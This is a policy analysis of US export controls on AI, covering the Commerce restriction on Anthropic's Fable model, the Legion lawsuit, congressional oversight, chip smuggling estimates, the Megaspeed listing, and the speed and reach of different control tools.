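When The Next Web asked Anthropic about the lawsuit, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Rozenshtein had said a week earlier that both sides wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was losing access to its customers, and the government risked damaging confidence in the American AI industry.

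Exporters also have a longer-term reason not to sue, since they prefer to avoid the regulatory scrutiny that a lawsuit invites, as Del Terzo notes. Anthropic would need to deal with Commerce again over its next model. Legion had no such relationship to protect and no part in the negotiations, so it had less to lose by suing.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, a week after Legion filed its complaint, and Legion dropped the case before the court ruled on any of its claims. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

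### Why short controls escape judgment

The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint in federal court. The dispute over Fable ended long before that deadline. The table compares how long some short controls lasted with how long earlier lawsuits took.

| Control or lawsuit | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Restriction on Fable | 18 days |
| Letter to the chip-software company Cadence | Six weeks |
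| Affiliates Rule, before its suspension | Six weeks |
| *Changji Esquel*, from the trial court's refusal of an injunction to the appeal ruling | Eight and a half months |
| *FedEx*, from the complaint to the appeal ruling | Three years |

A judge can suspend an order within days, or even hours, if a company asks for emergency relief. But the company usually has to show that it is likely to win, which the *Changji Esquel* standard makes difficult. It must also show that it will suffer irreparable harm and that suspending the order would serve the public interest. Judges may hesitate to find that a suspension serves the public interest when officials warn of a cyberattack.

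Once Commerce withdraws a control, a court will usually dismiss a challenge to it as moot, because federal courts decide only live disputes. Courts make exceptions when a dispute ends too quickly to litigate and is likely to happen again to the same plaintiff, and when a defendant stops its conduct but could easily resume it. Legion might have invoked either exception, since Commerce can send another letter at any time. The government would have answered that nobody could know whether the next letter would affect a model Legion used.

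### Does the 2026 tariff ruling help challengers?

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two others in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of vast economic and political importance. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

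Roberts refused to relax the doctrine for emergencies, writing that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) says that challengers can now use his reasoning against export restrictions too. They can also point out that an agency has never used a power this way before. That argument fits the June letter, because Commerce had apparently never before required a license for an AI model itself, rather than for its weights.

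Del Terzo applies the approach in Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion to ECRA. That approach depends partly on whether the president would have any constitutional power to act without the statute. A president has no inherent power to stop a private company from selling a civilian product abroad, so ECRA has to authorize the restriction clearly. The answer is less certain for military technology because the president commands the armed forces. An AI model that can write contracts and find software flaws falls somewhere between a civilian product and military technology.

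ECRA expressly authorizes export controls, which makes an export restriction much easier to defend than the tariffs were. In the tariff case, the government claimed a power to tax under a statute that let it "regulate" imports. This defense is stronger for chips and model weights than for the use of a hosted model, where the dispute is over whether anyone has exported anything.

A challenger in Washington would also have to reconcile the major questions doctrine with *Changji Esquel*, in which the D.C. Circuit held that rules for interpreting ambiguous statutes could not create the clear prohibition that an ultra vires claim needs. The doctrine may not help if it is only another such rule. But if it is a constitutional limit on executive power, as Gorsuch suggested, a challenger could argue that courts must apply it even to an action under ECRA. Only a minority of the justices have adopted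 Gorsuch's view of the doctrine.

### Appeals inside BIS

The EAR let a person directly harmed by a BIS decision appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the agency, normally within 45 days. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. An appeal can correct a junior official's mistake, but it would have been an odd remedy in June 2026 because the Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, reports to Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic.

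Companies cannot use this process to overturn a regulation. A company on the Entity List has to ask the interagency committee to remove it, and Moloney (2025) criticizes the removal process for long delays and a lack of transparency. Moloney recommends that the committee give listed companies factual reasons and cite the parts of ECRA that justify the listing. That would make it easier for a company to respond, though a court might still refuse to review the facts.

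### The House letter and Kessler's testimony

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter on June 18 with 12 questions and requested a reply by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). It is unclear whether Commerce sent one. Kessler addressed some of the same subjects at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026).

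| What the members asked in June | What Kessler said in July |
|---|---|
| Did Commerce follow the interagency and public notice process in section 4817? If not, why could it skip that process? | Commerce held no interagency review, and the law did not require one |
| Who carried out the technical evaluations behind the order? | Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses models |
| When and how did officials first raise concerns with Anthropic? | He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" |
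| Would Commerce restrict other developers in the same way? | Companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order's process |

Kessler explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. That is correct for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could also rely on section 4817, where Congress required an interagency process. ECRA more generally tells the Secretary to act "in consultation" with other departments. The government could argue that informal conversations are enough, and officials outside Commerce did take part in the decision.

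His answer on the technical evidence is also problematic because, according to Anthropic, researchers at the center he named thought Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Commerce may still have had good reasons to restrict the model, but it has not published any. Maldonado (2026) notes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the settlement produced no public standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government.

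Kessler's remark about "tools" gives a developer reason to expect a letter if it declines to share a model under the voluntary June executive order.

### What Congress can do

Congress can demand explanations, but officials may ignore its demands for a long time. At the same hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter from four committee chairmen about security risks in several industries. A committee can subpoena an agency that refuses to cooperate, though enforcing the subpoena can take months.

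ECRA requires Commerce to notify two committees before it amends the EAR, but not before it sends a letter to one company. The Act also requires an unclassified report to Congress, with a classified annex if necessary, according to the U.S. Code. The report can reveal a pattern of letters, but only after Commerce has sent them.

Lawmakers have more power over BIS's budget. When BIS sought to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Refusing the increase would leave BIS with fewer investigators, but Lutnick could still send a letter, which costs almost nothing. To stop such letters, Congress would have to forbid the department to spend money on a particular kind of order.

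Congress can also overturn a BIS rule under the Congressional Review Act, because section 4821 does not exempt ECRA rules from that law. Both houses would have to pass a resolution, and the president could veto it. The procedure does not cover rules aimed at a particular company, so it would probably not have worked against the June letter.

#### Proposals for a time limit

The Remote Access Security Act would expand Commerce's power over hosted models. The annual defense bill is a natural place for other changes, since Congress used it to pass ECRA in 2018 and to amend the act in December 2022.

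Maldonado wants the government to give developers of hosted models written notice, a chance to correct the problem, fixed deadlines and a way to appeal. Before restricting a model, the government would also have to show that people could not get the same dangerous ability from an open or foreign one. That test might have prevented the June order, since Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the disputed demonstration. But the test could be too strict for a model that makes an existing danger much cheaper or easier to exploit.

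*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency that would check an urgent claim within 72 hours. The agency could then impose a temporary order, but would have to publish written findings within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed that deadline, and courts could review the result.

Under that timetable, officials would have had an independent opinion on Amazon's jailbreak by about June 15. But if the government had still settled with Anthropic after 18 days, the written findings would not yet have been due. Congress could require findings for every emergency order, even one the government has already withdrawn.

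## What do sudden controls achieve, and how are they evaded?

In April 2025, Commerce sent a letter that stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Chinese companies had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, all of which kept running after the letter. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that those chips provide as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

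### The first weeks

The letter cost Nvidia about $10.5 billion in legal sales, by its own estimate, but smugglers made up some of the difference. According to the Financial Times, they moved more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips between April and July. That is only a tenth as much money, but many of the smuggled chips were newer models that deliver far more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison:

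Lost H20 sales: ($10.5 billion ÷ $18 billion) × 220,000 ≈ 128,000 H100-equivalents

Smuggled chips: about 44,000 H100-equivalents

Smugglers may therefore have replaced about a third of the lost computing power. The true share is probably lower, because BIS had already restricted the newer chips and some of them would have reached China anyway.

Buyers can prepare better when Commerce sets a compliance date in advance. Tom's Hardware reported that shipments to Malaysia rose 366 percent before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date in May 2025. Stockpiling may explain the increase, but the customs codes cover both AI servers and cheap laptops, and some of the goods may have been in Malaysia only for processing.

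The remote-access rule of November 2026 seems to have affected the rental market within days. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centers began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million chip rental in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). The 7 percent fall in price is small and may have had other causes too. If American customers take over the chips, the world's computing power will stay the same, but less of it will serve Chinese companies.

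### How many chips reach China illegally?

By the end of 2025, public allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have arrived in China. But the count could also be too low, because smugglers presumably try to avoid detection.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways:

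- **From the export side.** The researchers discounted the allegations for errors, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion. They allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
- **From the Chinese market.** They multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the volume each one handles, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000.

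Their combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CNAS (2025) also estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent.

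Trade records offer a partly independent check on estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although two countries often record the same trade differently. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted chips over six months. These figures come from documents rather than assumptions, but they are much smaller than the estimates.

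### Who enforces the controls?

BIS has few people and little money for the amount of trade it must police. In 2023, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The servers in one alleged smuggling scheme were worth $2.5 billion, about 20 times BIS's $122 million enforcement budget.

That scheme led to an indictment in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accuses three people of using a pass-through company and false documents to send American-assembled servers to China. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, so an inspector who counts machines without testing them could easily miss the diversion. Epoch AI identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro and notes that prosecutors allege $510 million worth of servers reached China in April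 and May 2025, about ten months before the indictment became public. BIS had stopped shipments to the pass-through company well before then.

Prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The department also says Commerce has raised export control penalties 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, though a few large cases could account for most of that increase.

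More investigators would not solve every problem, because the administration has sometimes chosen not to act. BIS added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 23, 2026. Officials had flagged more than 100 companies as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but the administration held off listing them to avoid escalating tensions with China, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

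### Buying and renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also get chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Many exporters thought this needed no license after May 2025, until BIS issued guidance a year later saying that it did. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) repeats one supply-chain source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips moved this way, but the source gave no method. Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it because Commerce had already told it about the requirement by letter. If Nvidia followed that letter, either most of the chips came from resellers or other manufacturers, or the estimate is too high.

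Renting chips abroad is simpler, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They used Nvidia chips in data centers there, so no chips had to enter China, and planned to take the finished models home.

The rental market is also much larger than the smuggling market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. Renting 7 percent of those 9 million would give Chinese customers as much computing power as all the smuggled chips, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

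### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company, has been accused of smuggling chips. But part of its known business, renting Nvidia chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was legal. Customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

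The missing 50,000 chips are grounds for suspicion but do not prove smuggling. Some might have been in storage or at places Nvidia did not check, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator, but C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, suppliers would have needed a license to sell Megaspeed advanced chips from November 2023 onward.

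Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

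BIS listed Megaspeed and six linked companies on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A data center landlord had also removed Megaspeed as a tenant before BIS acted, Tom's Hardware reported. By the time of the listing, the case had become a political scandal over Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless.

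In listing the companies, BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, which is not a finding of guilt. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore had investigated Alice Huang and found no basis for prosecution, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country was still investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent hardware on to other countries.

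*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) describes a dispute over the listing's wording. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out the footnote it often uses to cover foreign-made goods, and questioned whether the listing could block AI chips. BIS replied that it could, because its advanced computing rule already covers those chips everywhere. BIS seems right, but the missing footnote could still matter for other foreign-made equipment.

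### How far behind are Chinese developers?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, and it includes rented and smuggled chips. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on what Chinese companies would need, reached nearly the same number, but its author called the method less precise and warned that both estimates could be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power and excluding smuggled chips.

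The gap between models is much smaller than the gap between chips. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Ahmed reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the latest restrictions take effect (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, 2026).

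None of these numbers measures the controls' effect, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done without them. China's supply of chips also depends on its own government, which restricted H20 imports after the United States had relaxed its ban. A model's performance depends on training methods and data as well as chips, and Chinese developers can learn from American models through distillation. A three-month gap could mean that the controls do little, or that they are holding back developers who would otherwise have caught up.

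The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, has the most direct account of what may happen next. Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The sources also said that Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, had missed its November target for its next flagship model and might not release it until 2027. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' defenses against distillation, so chip controls are not the only cause. Moonshot's forecast is for a complete cutoff, which the November rule may not produce, and a company might exaggerate the damage if it hopes to get the rule relaxed.

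Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025. It was still releasing models in November 2026, when it said a new design let its latest model match others three or four times its size.

### What the controls cost

American chipmakers lose sales at once, and they may not get the customers back when a control ends. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 percent, and Chinese manufacturers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips as their government pushes data centers to buy domestic products.

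Counting chips makes the Chinese industry look stronger than it is. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. China is therefore a long way from replacing Nvidia's chips, but a large protected market gives its manufacturers revenue and an incentive to do so.

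Partner countries also bear some of the burden of enforcement. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune reported, and he set up a task force to tighten the rules. BIS relies on this kind of help because it cannot search a warehouse in Johor by itself. Yet much of Malaysia's data center industry relies on the foreign customers that the controls discourage. If governments come to see the controls as unpredictable, as European officials did when Anthropic's models became unavailable in June 2026, they may be less willing to help enforce them.

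### What each tool could do in a day, a month and a year

Suppose officials learn that a new AI system poses an acute danger. The table shows what each tool could plausibly achieve if the companies it binds comply.

| Tool | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the developer of a hosted model | Ends foreign access, and possibly all access | Gives the developer time to improve safeguards | Loses value if other models gain the same ability |
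| Letter or rule on unpublished weights | Stops the developer from sending them abroad | Keeps them in the country, barring theft | Same, but has no effect on copies already abroad |
| Letters to chip suppliers | Stop their shipments | Cut legal supply; smugglers replace part of it | Slow the growth of the buyer's computing power |
| Entity List | Binds all suppliers once BIS publishes the listing | The buyer may turn to front companies | Depends on inspections and prosecutions |
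| Rule on overseas data centers | Blocks new chips for covered uses | Some customers cancel or move | May delay new models |
| Prosecution | Almost nothing | Arrests, if investigators are ready | Deters some smugglers |

On the first day of a sudden control, Commerce has the most power over a hosted model, because the provider can switch it off. Chip controls do little that quickly, because a developer that already has its chips can continue a training run and keep using the finished model.

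The installed chips would be enough for a long time. One percent of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 28,000. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 control on weights, in about 104 days:

990 trillion × 0.4 × 28,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.1 × 10^19) ≈ 9 million seconds ≈ 104 days

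A complete and perfectly enforced chip embargo would not prevent that run. Its effect would build over a year or more, because developers elsewhere would keep adding chips. If the rest of the world doubled its computing power while China's stayed the same, China's share would fall from an eighth to about a fifteenth.

Commerce has one way to affect some installed chips quickly, which is to withdraw its May 2026 permission for data centers to keep using chips that exporters sent without a required license. Most operators in Malaysia or Singapore would probably take a withdrawal seriously because they need American suppliers, but a data center in China that runs smuggled chips has much less to lose.

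Once a model's weights have spread, they are harder to control than chips. After a theft, officials could only try to limit the chips available to run the stolen copy, and a thief who needs just a few servers could rent or buy them almost anywhere.
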